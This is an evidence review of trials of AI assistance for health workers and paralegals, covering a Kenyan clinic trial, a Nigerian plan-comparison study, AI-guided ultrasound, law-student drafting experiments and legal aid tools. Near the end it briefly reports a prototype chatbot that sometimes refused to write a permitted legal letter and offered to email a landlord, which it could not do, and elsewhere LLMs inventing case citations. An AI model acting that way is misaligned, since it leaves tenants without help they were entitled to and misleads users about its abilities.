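*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a more rigorous test of what happened to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 patients who had agreed to take part. The tool used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

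The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, died, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants called patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which officers had AI, then decided which events counted as treatment failures.

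Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 per cent (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are also compatible with anything from a 45 per cent reduction to an 8 per cent increase.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without it | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
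|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Antibiotics used correctly in patients with fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 132 of 2,799 (4.7%) | 153 of 2,783 (5.5%) | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
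| Eligible children referred to a nutritionist | 44 of 130 (34%) | 35 of 120 (29%) | 1.14 (0.61 to 2.13) |

The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the notes better when the officer had AI. They were more likely to approve of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74), the treatment plan (1.71) and the completeness of the notes (1.68). But none of the specific decisions in the table clearly improved. Some of the groups were small, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. Both the decisions and the more general ratings of the notes are process measures, which assess the care and not the patient's health afterwards.

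The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool did not raise throughput. Patients were equally satisfied. Using the model cost four cents a patient. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents a patient lower with AI, which would more than cover the cost of using the model, but not the cost of building the software and training staff.

Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda, and OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial.

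### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The odds of treatment failure were about 8 per cent higher with AI before adjustment, but 23 per cent lower after it. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their count of patients by clinic suggests a reason.

Assigning officers at random gave the two groups similar numbers of officers, but not similar numbers of patients at each clinic. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the figures were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there will look worse regardless of the tool's effect.

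A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result. The tool cuts failures by a fifth at both, but most patients in the AI group go to the clinic where failures are common, so the AI group has a higher failure rate overall.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with few failures | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic with many failures | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
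| Both clinics together | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The trial's adjusted analysis compares patients within clinics, which removes much of this distortion. It also accounts for differences between officers, so if a few officers in the AI group had unusually many failures, they would raise the group's raw failure rate more than its adjusted rate. Without the number of failures for each clinic and officer, readers cannot tell which explanation matters more.

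The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it compares more similar patients, but the result changed direction after adjustment, so it deserves less confidence than if it hadn't. The paper also reports that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

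### What a rare outcome does to a trial

A trial's ability to detect a difference in treatment failure depends mostly on the number of failures, and this one recorded only 196 among more than 9,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes.

If the true effect is the 23 per cent reduction that the trial estimated, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, according to a standard calculation with the same allowance for similarities among an officer's patients. A trial the size of this one would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect on deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer still, would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the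 researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000.

The paper's claim in its abstract that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure" is too strong. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a useful one. The paper's central estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be well worth four cents a visit. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

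The trial may have underestimated AI Consult's usefulness, because some officers in the control group had probably used it before and may have kept some of what they learned. Penda had offered the earlier version to its staff in 2024, and the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended.

### What happened after red alerts

Physicians on the trial's panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the software had raised a red alert. They considered 92 per cent of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The panel thought the officers' response was justified in only 28 per cent.

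So the officers probably left much sound advice unused. Unlike in the 2025 study, Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts in this trial. Some officers were also used to writing their notes after the patient had left for the pharmacy, Korom and colleagues found, so advice about the prescription came too late.

However, the panel was judging from the record. An officer may have had a good reason to disregard an alert, such as a patient refusing a test, and not written it down. The 28 per cent therefore likely makes the officers look somewhat worse than they were, though it would take many unrecorded reasons to explain the whole gap.

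### Plans compared with the patient in Nigeria

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), Abaluck, Pless and colleagues addressed the problem of unrecorded information by having physicians examine the same patients as 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria. These workers hold a three-year diploma in outreach, basic care, maternal health and referral. They usually work under a nurse or physician, but in understaffed public clinics they may be the only clinician a patient sees.

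Each of the 660 patients first saw a health worker, who wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. The worker then received feedback from an LLM and could revise the plan. Next, a physician examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the worker's two plans without being told which was which. The LLM was OpenAI's o1-mini, in a version from September 2024, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry.

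This within-patient design compares assisted and unassisted plans for the same patient, so differences between patients or clinics cannot distort the comparison as they could in the Kenya study. But nobody carried out the workers' plans, so the study could not measure whether patients recovered better.

It is still a fairly direct test of whether AI can extend the workers' reach, because they said they would normally have referred 77 per cent of these patients to a physician. If AI could supply the expertise they lacked, their plans should have moved closer to the physicians'.

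In response to the feedback, the workers changed the prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, the diagnoses for 41 per cent and the tests for 33 per cent. For 95 per cent of patients, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care.

The physicians saw less benefit. Because of an error in the ratings system, only the later patients had properly blinded ratings, and Abaluck and colleagues could use 450 of them. The physicians found an error in 64 per cent of the unassisted plans, and the assisted plans were not statistically significantly better. The feedback did reduce the share of plans with a missing medicine, from 38.3 to 35.8 per cent, and the share with missing care instructions by about as much. It also led workers to order more tests that the physicians considered of little use. There was weak evidence that AI prevented a few of the most harmful plans.

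The feedback had mixed effects on laboratory testing too. The researchers tested patients with symptoms of malaria, urinary tract infection or anaemia for those conditions, whether or not anyone had ordered a test. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more urine and anaemia tests that did. The 27 added anaemia tests detected one case, and the 15 added urine tests also detected one. At about 50 cents a test, the extra tests might still be worthwhile.

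One worker misapplied sound feedback from the LLM. It had advised making sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug happened to be right.

Abaluck and colleagues then used another LLM, GPT-5, to classify the tool's advice. The tool had suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. About 53 per cent would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35 per cent would have taken it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The workers followed a third of the suggestions. Of those, 58 per cent brought the plan closer, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which to follow. They had enough training to use the tool, but not enough to judge its advice reliably.

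### What reviewers can learn from notes

Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes of 59 of the Nigerian patients, without having met them. They judged that the AI cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63 per cent. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of 4 points, which could have been due to chance.

The researchers had chosen these patients because their plans looked especially harmful or had changed a lot, so the figures don't describe patients in general. But the two groups of doctors did reach different conclusions about the same plans. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted workers to treat it, and the academic physicians gave more credit for this than the clinic physicians did.

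The laboratory tests did not cover blood pressure, so they don't show which group of physicians was right. The physicians who met the patients knew things that the notes left out, perhaps including that a patient was unlikely to take blood pressure tablets for years. But the academic physicians had more training and may have been better at recognising a long-term risk.

The LLM also reads the same notes as the reviewer, so neither can allow for what the notes leave out. If a health worker never asks about chest pain, the LLM can make the plan fit the notes better without improving it for the patient. Abaluck and colleagues tested part of this by giving the LLM the physicians' descriptions of the patients instead of the workers'. Its advice about laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's, so poor notes were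 only part of the problem.

Reviewers can also be swayed by presentation. Rutunda, Williams and Mateen (2026), *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings*, compared LLMs' answers with those of doctors and nurses in Rwanda, and evaluators appeared to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers to the clinicians' brief ones. At Penda, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the model may have written some of the text that the trial's reviewers rated highly. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rather than physicians grade the visits, the measured fall in treatment errors grew from 13 to 22 per cent. The larger figure may only reflect a bias in GPT-4.1 towards the style of the tool, which used a model from the same company.

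Notes are still worth reviewing because they can show a wrong dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and a complete record helps the next clinician. The Kenyan reviews are good evidence that AI Consult improved what officers wrote down, reasonable evidence that it improved some of their decisions, and weak evidence that patients were better off.

### Why better plans may not mean healthier patients

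Studies of AI in healthcare often have difficulty showing effects on patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between outcomes that researchers can clearly attribute to an LLM and outcomes that matter more to patients, such as deaths, which have many other causes. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, of which eight reported effects on clinicians and only five on patients.

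The simplest explanation for the gap between notes and outcomes in the Kenyan trial is that patients did benefit but the trial was too small to show it. There are other plausible explanations. Many primary care patients have infections that clear up whatever the clinician does. For a patient with high blood pressure, a better plan could prevent a stroke years later, which a 14-day follow-up would miss. Penda's care was also unusually good already. An earlier system of fixed reminders, introduced alongside other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40 to over 90 per cent. The same tool might achieve more at a clinic with lower standards, although such a clinic might also be worse at implementing it.

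CONCERN, the early-warning system based on nurses' charting, had an easier task in its hospital trial. The patients were already in hospital, where deterioration can be fatal within hours, and people equipped to treat them responded quickly to its warnings. The trial was also more than six times as large. AI advice seems most likely to produce a measurable benefit where the danger is immediate and someone can act on the warning.

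Stronger models might help, but perhaps less than expected. GPT-4o and o1-mini are far behind the leading models of late 2026. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because officers would not wait for a slower model, but that compromise is probably less necessary now. Better advice could have helped substantially in Nigeria, where more than a third of the suggestions pointed away from the physician's plan. In Kenya, the physicians already approved of most of the red alerts, and the larger problem was that officers did not act on them. Both problems remain if the model has no information about a symptom.

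A tool that asks questions during the consultation might fill in some of the missing information. PATH's *CHEWA* (2025) describes a planned study of how a voice assistant affects Nigerian community health extension workers' decisions and patient safety. No trial appears to have reported results yet on diagnosis and treatment by nurses, clinical officers or community health workers using one of the leading 2026 models.

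### Ultrasound guided by AI

A nurse using AI for ultrasound needs more help handling the probe than making a diagnosis. Learning to angle the probe for a clear view of the heart normally takes long training. Guidance software analyses the live picture, shows the user how to move the probe, and indicates when the view is good enough to record. It uses a deep learning model trained on ultrasound images, not an LLM.

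*Utility of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices to Acquire Echocardiograms for Limited Diagnostic Use* (Narang et al., 2021) tested AI guidance software with eight nurses who had never performed a heart scan. After training with the software, each nurse scanned 30 patients, and a sonographer scanned the same patients without AI. Five cardiologists assessed the images without knowing who had taken them. The nurses' scans were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber and to check for fluid around the heart in 98.8 per cent of patients, and to judge the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 per cent.

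Baloescu and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for the lungs in *Artificial Intelligence–Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*. Health workers who were not ultrasound experts used AI guidance to scan 176 patients, and 98.3 per cent of their scans were of diagnostic quality. Experts scanning the same patients without AI did not do significantly better.

In both studies, specialists still interpreted the images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age From Blind Ultrasound Sweeps* (Stringer et al., 2024) tested software that interpreted them instead. Novices in Zambia and North Carolina moved a probe across pregnant women's abdomens without looking for any particular view, and the software estimated the age of the pregnancy. Between 14 and 27 weeks, its average error was 3.2 days, compared with 3.0 days for trained sonographers using better machines.

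In these cases, AI clearly narrows the gap between less and more expert workers. A nurse who can scan a heart can do part of a sonographer's job, and a clinic without a sonographer can send the images to a cardiologist elsewhere. But the pregnancy scan needs so little training that a clinic could assign it to someone less qualified than a nurse. That would extend the clinic's reach without making nurses' expertise more valuable.

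Ultrasound guidance probably works better than advice on diagnosis because the task is narrower and the software uses images of the patient's body rather than someone's notes. The user can also see at once whether moving the probe has improved the picture, whereas a clinical officer may never find out whether a changed prescription helped. These studies measured the quality of images and estimates, but not whether patients were treated sooner or recovered better, or how many scans a nurse could fit in alongside her other work.

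## Paralegal work and legal aid

A paralegal can often check an LLM's answer by opening the cited case or contract, whereas a clinical officer may never learn whether its advice was right. In controlled experiments, AI tools have mostly cut the time legal tasks take by 12 to 37 per cent, and newer tools have also improved the quality of the work. However, nearly all the participants were law students, and the times do not include a supervising lawyer's review. Legal aid organisations hope to use the saved time to help people they now turn away, but the evidence that they can do so consists mostly of estimates by staff and developers.

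### The tasks and the tools

| Task | What the paralegal or legal assistant does | What AI tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Takes the caller's story, checks income and conflicts of interest | Voice agents and chatbots ask the opening questions and record the answers |
| Document review | Finds dates, sums and admissions in a file | Software highlights passages or extracts them with page references |
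| Research | Finds statutes and cases | Research assistants search a legal database and draft an answer with citations |
| Drafting | Writes letters, contracts and court papers | LLMs write a first draft from the facts and a template |
| Filing | Completes court forms and meets deadlines | Software fills in forms and looks for missing documents |
| Client contact | Explains what happens next, collects papers, keeps the client involved | LLMs translate letters or put them into plainer English |

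The main experiments cover review, research and drafting, which produce answers or documents that researchers can time and grade. They provide little evidence about filing or client contact, though a missed deadline can lose a case even when the paperwork is good.

### Looking up the law before answering

An LLM working without documents writes its answer from patterns it learned in training. It does not look up the cases it cites, so it can produce a plausible name, court and year for a case that never existed. Such an error is one kind of hallucination, a false statement that an LLM presents as fact. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a tool first searches a collection of documents, then passes the relevant extracts to the LLM, which answers from them and links to them.

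Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe one such tool in detail. Researchers at Stanford built it with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for debt cases in which the person sued never responded. Before the court gives the debt collector a default judgment, a win without a contest, its staff must confirm that the filings meet a list of legal requirements. The filings average about 55 pages. The tool handles each requirement as follows:

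1. Software converts the filings, some of them scanned images, into text and splits them by page.
2. It represents each page as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, then picks the 4 or 10 pages closest to the question, such as when the debtor last paid.
3. An LLM, GPT-4.1, copies out the quotes and tables that bear on the question.
4. An ordinary program looks for each quote in the original filing and discards any it cannot find.
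5. The LLM uses the remaining quotes to write a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the pages.

The fourth step keeps invented quotations from reaching the reviewer, but it does not help if the search missed the right page or the LLM misread a real quote. In legal research, the tool may also cite a real case for a point the case does not support, or cite one that a later court has overruled.

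Some companies oversold retrieval. LexisNexis, which publishes legal databases, promised "hallucination-free" citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested its research assistant and those of its rival Thomson Reuters, and found that each hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, which was still less often than GPT-4 on its own. The products date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current versions. General chatbots can now search the web too, so a paralegal can no longer tell from the type of product whether an answer rests on a source, and has to look for the link and open it.

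### Experiments on research and drafting

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of how an LLM affects people's legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 59 law students at the University of Minnesota each drafted four documents that a junior lawyer might be asked to write: a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page of an employee handbook about breaks for expressing breast milk, and a memo advising a client whether a product needed an allergy warning. Paralegals draft documents like these too, although a lawyer has to take responsibility for the advice in the memo.

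The students first had about two hours of training on GPT-4. One group then used it for the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo, so each group was the comparison group for the other. The researchers graded the work on a 4-point scale without knowing who had used GPT-4.

| Task | Minutes without GPT-4 | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade |
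|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Employee handbook | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

An average student would have taken about 8.5 hours to do all four tasks without GPT-4 and 6.9 hours with it, or 19 per cent less. Only the contract improved by a statistically significant amount, about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+. GPT-4 helped least with the memo, which required students to read four court decisions and reason from them.

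The weakest students improved most on the contract and the complaint, much as Noy and Zhang found with professional writers. Weak and strong students saved similar amounts of time. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), an earlier experiment with law exams, found that GPT-4 helped with multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays.

The grades are more reliable than the times, because students timed themselves and knew when they were using GPT-4. Twenty-two participants also dropped out, and the researchers replaced them from a waiting list. If people who disliked working with GPT-4 were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its benefits.

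A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), found larger gains in quality. It tested two newer tools with 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan. One tool, Vincent AI from the legal technology company vLex, retrieves legal sources. It was built on GPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024). The other, OpenAI's o1-preview, is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI, assigned at random. The tasks included an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint.

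LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results from the working paper:

| | Vincent AI (retrieval) | o1-preview (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, in four of six tasks | 8 to 15% | 10 to 28% |
| Time saved, in five of six tasks | 14 to 37% | 12 to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

Needham (2025) reports in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* that students who used Vincent AI or o1-preview got better grades, mostly because their writing was clearer, better organised and more professional. o1-preview also improved their legal analysis in three tasks. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate, and students using Vincent AI made up about as many things as students without AI.

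AI did not improve the one contract in this trial, a non-disclosure agreement, but in the GPT-4 trial the contract was the task that improved most. A paralegal therefore cannot assume that AI will help with a type of document just because it helped in one experiment.

The 2026 journal article reports that the tools raised productivity by 50 to 130 per cent in five of the six tasks. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the table. If o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving had occurred on the same task, quality per hour would have risen by 78 per cent (1.28 ÷ 0.72). Yet the working paper reports that o1-preview's largest productivity gain was 140 per cent. The researchers may have calculated a ratio of quality to time for each student and then averaged the ratios, in which case a few very fast students could have raised the average. The separate figures for time and quality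 are safer to rely on.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues tested whether using AI early in a project weakens a person's own reasoning. About 100 law students worked in stages. Those who used AI to pull together the legal sources did that stage 50 to 70 per cent better and faster. Everyone then wrote a legal analysis without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. AI seems to have given them a sounder starting point without stopping them from learning the material.

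In the last stage, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak drafts often improved, while some strong ones got worse. Part of this pattern would appear even if AI had no effect, because an unusually high mark is partly luck and the next mark tends to be lower. No group revised without AI, so the trial cannot show how much of the pattern was due to luck. Still, experienced paralegals have some reason to use AI for gathering material and to be more careful about letting it rewrite drafts they are happy with.

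### Experiments on reading documents

The kind of AI help can matter a great deal in document review. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, asked 206 law students to read three complaints and answer questions about them. Students were randomly assigned to see a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality. The summary made no difference, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. Many of the questions were about details that a one-sentence summary leaves out, such as the state in which a company had its address for service.

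Two lawyers both judged the AI summary fit to publish for 58 out of 100 complaints, and Nielsen and colleagues chose only from those 58. The experiment therefore shows the software's effect when it works well, and doesn't test how readers cope with its mistakes. Thomson Reuters supplied the software and employed two of the researchers, although ETH Zurich paid for the study under a contract that protected its independence.

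The Los Angeles trial included the tool's mistakes, and its task resembles the routine checking that paralegals do. Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students to stand in for court staff and gave them 80 minutes of training. Each reviewed 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case, and a random half saw the tool's recommendations. On average, the tool raised accuracy on each requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on it by 12.8 seconds, or 26 per cent. Over the seven requirements, this saved about a minute and a half per case.

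The tool helped most when the evidence was scattered over many pages. Students with it made 62 per cent fewer errors about the amount owed and 47 per cent fewer about the date of the last payment and whether the claim was filed in time. They made only 5 per cent fewer errors about whether the judgment requested matched the original claim, which required comparing a few specific places in the file. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students had avoided.

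The gain could matter to the people being sued, only 6 per cent of whom respond. The court receives up to 30,000 of these requests a year, and its research attorneys have about four minutes for each. In a random sample of 92, the court had rejected none, although the researchers found defects in six that should have prevented judgment. Saving a minute and a half on each of 30,000 requests would free about 750 hours a year. The court's attorneys already work faster than the students did, so they would probably save less. They might do better to spend the saved time finding more defects.

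### What law students can show about paralegals

Law students know more legal theory than most paralegals but have less practice at routine work. An experienced paralegal already has templates for a standard contract, so GPT-4 might save her less time than it saved a student drafting from scratch. She may also be better at spotting a draft that the local court would reject. A new legal assistant with no legal education might save more time but miss more errors. These trials compared stronger and weaker law students, so they don't show how the effects vary with training.

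Two very small studies of practising staff found time savings. In one, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints for a commercial subscription service. Nielsen and colleagues report that highlighting cut their checking time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. In the other, cited by Worledge and colleagues, four software lawyers saved substantial time checking dataset licences, but the study did not measure whether their accuracy changed.

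The models in the drafting trials date from 2023 and 2024 and are well behind those of late 2026. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026), sixteen American professors judged short answers to questions from contracts courses without knowing who had written them. They preferred the LLMs' answers to their fellow professors' about 75 per cent of the time. Tutoring is not casework, but the result suggests that a current model would contribute more to a draft than GPT-4 did in 2023. Merali found that people using newer models did not hand in better work, but law students in the later drafting trial did better with the 2024 tools than those in the earlier trial had with GPT-4. That comparison is rough, since the two trials used different tasks.

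### What legal aid staff report

Legal aid organisations give free help to people on low incomes with problems such as eviction and debt. According to LawSites, low-income Americans receive no help, or too little, with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems. The Legal Services Corporation (LSC), which distributes federal money for legal aid, estimates that nearly half the people who qualify are turned away for lack of resources. An ordinary law firm may need fewer paralegals if each works faster. But a legal aid office has more clients waiting than it can serve, so it can use the saved time to take more cases, as long as its funders do not cut its budget.

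In May 2025, Everlaw, which sells legal software, and several partners, including LawSites, surveyed 112 legal aid professionals. Ninety per cent said that using AI to its full potential would let them serve more clients, and 46 per cent put the increase at up to a quarter. These are forecasts, and people keen on AI may have been more willing to answer. Legal Aid of North Carolina, which 300,000 people a year ask for help, is testing a voice agent that takes initial details from callers at any hour and in several languages. If it works, more callers will get through, but the organisation's 200 lawyers will still have to handle the cases.

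*Generative AI and Legal Aid* (Chien and Kim, 2025) reports a field study in which 91 people in legal aid had up to two months' access to paid AI tools. Afterwards, 90 per cent reported higher productivity and 75 per cent planned to keep using the tools. Participants limited the risk by choosing tasks in which an error would do less harm or be easier to catch: summaries, preliminary research, first drafts, and translation into another language or out of legal jargon. At the start, men were much more likely than women to use the tools and find them valuable, but women had caught up by the end.

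Chien and Kim also gave a random subset of participants "concierge" support, which consisted of office hours, individual assistance and examples of how colleagues used the tools. This group did significantly better on a range of measures. The finding is useful to managers, who may otherwise buy subscriptions and leave staff to work out how to use them. The AI tool at Penda Health in Kenya also had a larger effect once managers began coaching staff.

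But the random assignment does not measure the effect of AI, because everyone in the trial had the tools, as LSC explains in its account of the study. If participants with support had closed 12 cases a month and those without it had closed 10, the two extra cases would be the effect of the support. Measuring the effect of AI would have required a third group without the tools, whose members might have closed 9 cases a month, or 11.

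The 90 per cent figure is also self-reported. The nurses in German care homes did save time, but only half as much as they believed. The legal aid staff probably gained something too, since three quarters of them wanted to keep the tools, but these figures do not show how much they gained or whether more clients got help.

### Letters for disabled tenants

Legal Design Lab's *Demand Letter AI* (2025) describes in detail how a tool might extend a legal aid group's reach, drawing on a Stanford student project with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino, in southern California. The society has only a handful of intake paralegals and housing lawyers, and its hotline gets more than 100 calls a day from tenants. It serves 9,000 to 10,000 clients a year, but an estimated 15,000 more calls never lead to help.

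Some callers need a letter asking their landlord to change a rule because of a disability, for example to allow a service dog in a building that bans pets. At present, a member of the intake staff, often a paralegal, takes the call and checks that the tenant is eligible. A lawyer then interviews the tenant again, often days later. The lawyer or a paralegal may draft the letter, but when they are too busy, the tenant writes it from a template. Lawyers do not always have time to review these letters properly before they go out.

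The students built a chatbot to take over after the first call:

1. It asks the tenant about the disability, the change requested, the landlord and any earlier correspondence.
2. It drafts a letter in the society's format, citing federal and Californian housing law.
3. It sends the draft to a housing lawyer, with a summary or transcript of the interview.
4. The lawyer corrects and approves the letter, and the tenant sends it.

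The project began with a telephone assistant, but its script had more than 100 questions and testers found it tedious, so the team narrowed the task to the letter. Early versions of the chatbot sometimes refused to write a legal letter, asked the same question repeatedly or offered to email the landlord, which it could not do. The students fixed most of these faults by rewriting the chatbot's instructions, but it still occasionally repeated itself.

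In simulated interviews, the chatbot took 10 to 15 minutes to collect the facts and a few seconds to write the letter. The society's lawyers considered the drafts 80 to 90 per cent ready to send. The team estimated that the tool would save 1.5 to 2.5 hours of staff time per client, but the society had not put the prototype into service when the project ended in 2025.

The estimate is probably too high as an average, because it assumes that a lawyer would otherwise spend two or three hours on the letter. When the tenant writes it, the lawyer only checks it hurriedly, and reviewing an AI draft could take longer than that. Those tenants would benefit from a better letter, but the society would not save two hours.

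It is also unclear how many of the 15,000 lost calls the tool could help the society answer, because it is used only after somebody has picked up the phone. Suppose it saves two hours on each of ten letters a week. If an intake call takes half an hour, those 20 hours would cover 40 more calls a week, or about 2,000 a year. That would be a substantial improvement, but the society would have to spend the saved time answering calls, and the new callers would then need help from the same lawyers.

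The design extends the society's reach more than the paralegal's. The chatbot conducts the detailed interview and writes the draft, which a paralegal might have learned to do, and the lawyer checks the work. The society could instead let the paralegal run the software during the first call, ask the follow-up questions herself and send a finished draft to the lawyer. The tenant would tell the story once, to a person, and the paralegal would do more of what the lawyer does now. That version would be closer to what Autor has in mind, though it would take more of the paralegal's time per call.

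### The cost of checking

In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By one count, AI hallucinations have been found in more than 1,600 cases. The count shows that many people file AI's output without opening the sources, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

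The trial with Vincent AI and o1-preview counted hallucinations in the work students handed in, so it gives a rough idea of how many get past a user who is trying to do good work. If every student finished, each tool was used for 254 assignments, which works out to about one hallucination per 23 assignments with o1-preview and one per 85 with Vincent AI. Current models should do better, but an office that files hundreds of documents a year would need a very low rate before it could stop checking.

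A little extra review by a lawyer can use up the savings. At median American salaries, a minute of a lawyer's time costs as much as about two and a half minutes of a paralegal's. In the first Minnesota trial, GPT-4 cut the time spent on the contract by 22 minutes. If a paralegal had saved that time, nine more minutes of a lawyer's review would have cancelled the financial gain. For the employee handbook page, three more minutes would have cancelled it. The trial's times should already include the students' own checking, because the researchers told them to stop when they would feel comfortable giving the work to a supervising lawyer.

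Checking takes the most time when AI has replaced the reading as well as the writing. A paralegal who found ten cases herself has read them by the time she cites them. If the tool found them, she still has to read them, and at five minutes each that takes 50 minutes, more than GPT-4 saved on any of the four tasks. If she skips the reading, she saves time but risks missing an error. This may be why GPT-4 helped so little with the memo, since students had to understand the same four decisions with or without it.

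AI is more likely to save time when checking an answer is much quicker than finding it. In Los Angeles, a student could click a link and see the date of the last payment highlighted on the page, instead of searching 55 pages for it. But a link to one page doesn't show whether another page contradicts that page, so the reviewer still has to decide when to search further.

Some facts are not in any document. A letter to a landlord may cite the right statutes and still be wrong about when the tenant first asked for permission to keep a dog. The lawyer can compare the draft with the transcript in the 10 to 20 minutes that the Stanford team allowed for review, but if the tenant's answer was unclear, somebody has to call the tenant.

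## Whether a trained worker using AI does better than AI alone

Most trials of AI in nursing, primary care and legal work compare people who have a tool with people who don't. But an employer who has already bought the tool has to choose between paying someone to work with it and letting it do the task alone. The few relevant studies mostly involve doctors. On written cases and medical images, doctors using AI have often done no better than a good system by itself. Several recent studies include nurses and nurse practitioners, but usually as a comparison group without AI. No published trial appears to have compared a paralegal using AI with the same AI on its own.

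### The test

A worker complements a tool on a task only if the two together do better than the tool alone, by enough to cover the worker's cost. Suppose software fills in a court form and a paralegal spends 15 minutes checking it, which costs about $7 at median American pay. If a faulty form costs $500 to fix, she has to catch about 15 faulty forms per 1,000 to cover that cost. If the software produces only 10 faulty forms per 1,000, catching all of them isn't enough. But if a faulty form could lose the client a $10,000 claim, catching one per 1,000 is enough.

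If a trained worker using AI does better than AI alone, that shows the task benefits from having a person involved, but it doesn't show that the person needs training. To earn higher pay for their expertise, nurses and paralegals using AI must also do better than lower-paid, less trained workers using the same AI.

Whether a trained worker using AI does better than AI alone depends largely on the task. AI competes most directly with workers on thinking, such as choosing a diagnosis or a legal argument. Other tasks are physical and need someone in the room, or relational, such as calming a patient or getting a client to admit an awkward fact. The law also often requires a person to answer for the result, whether or not that person improves it.

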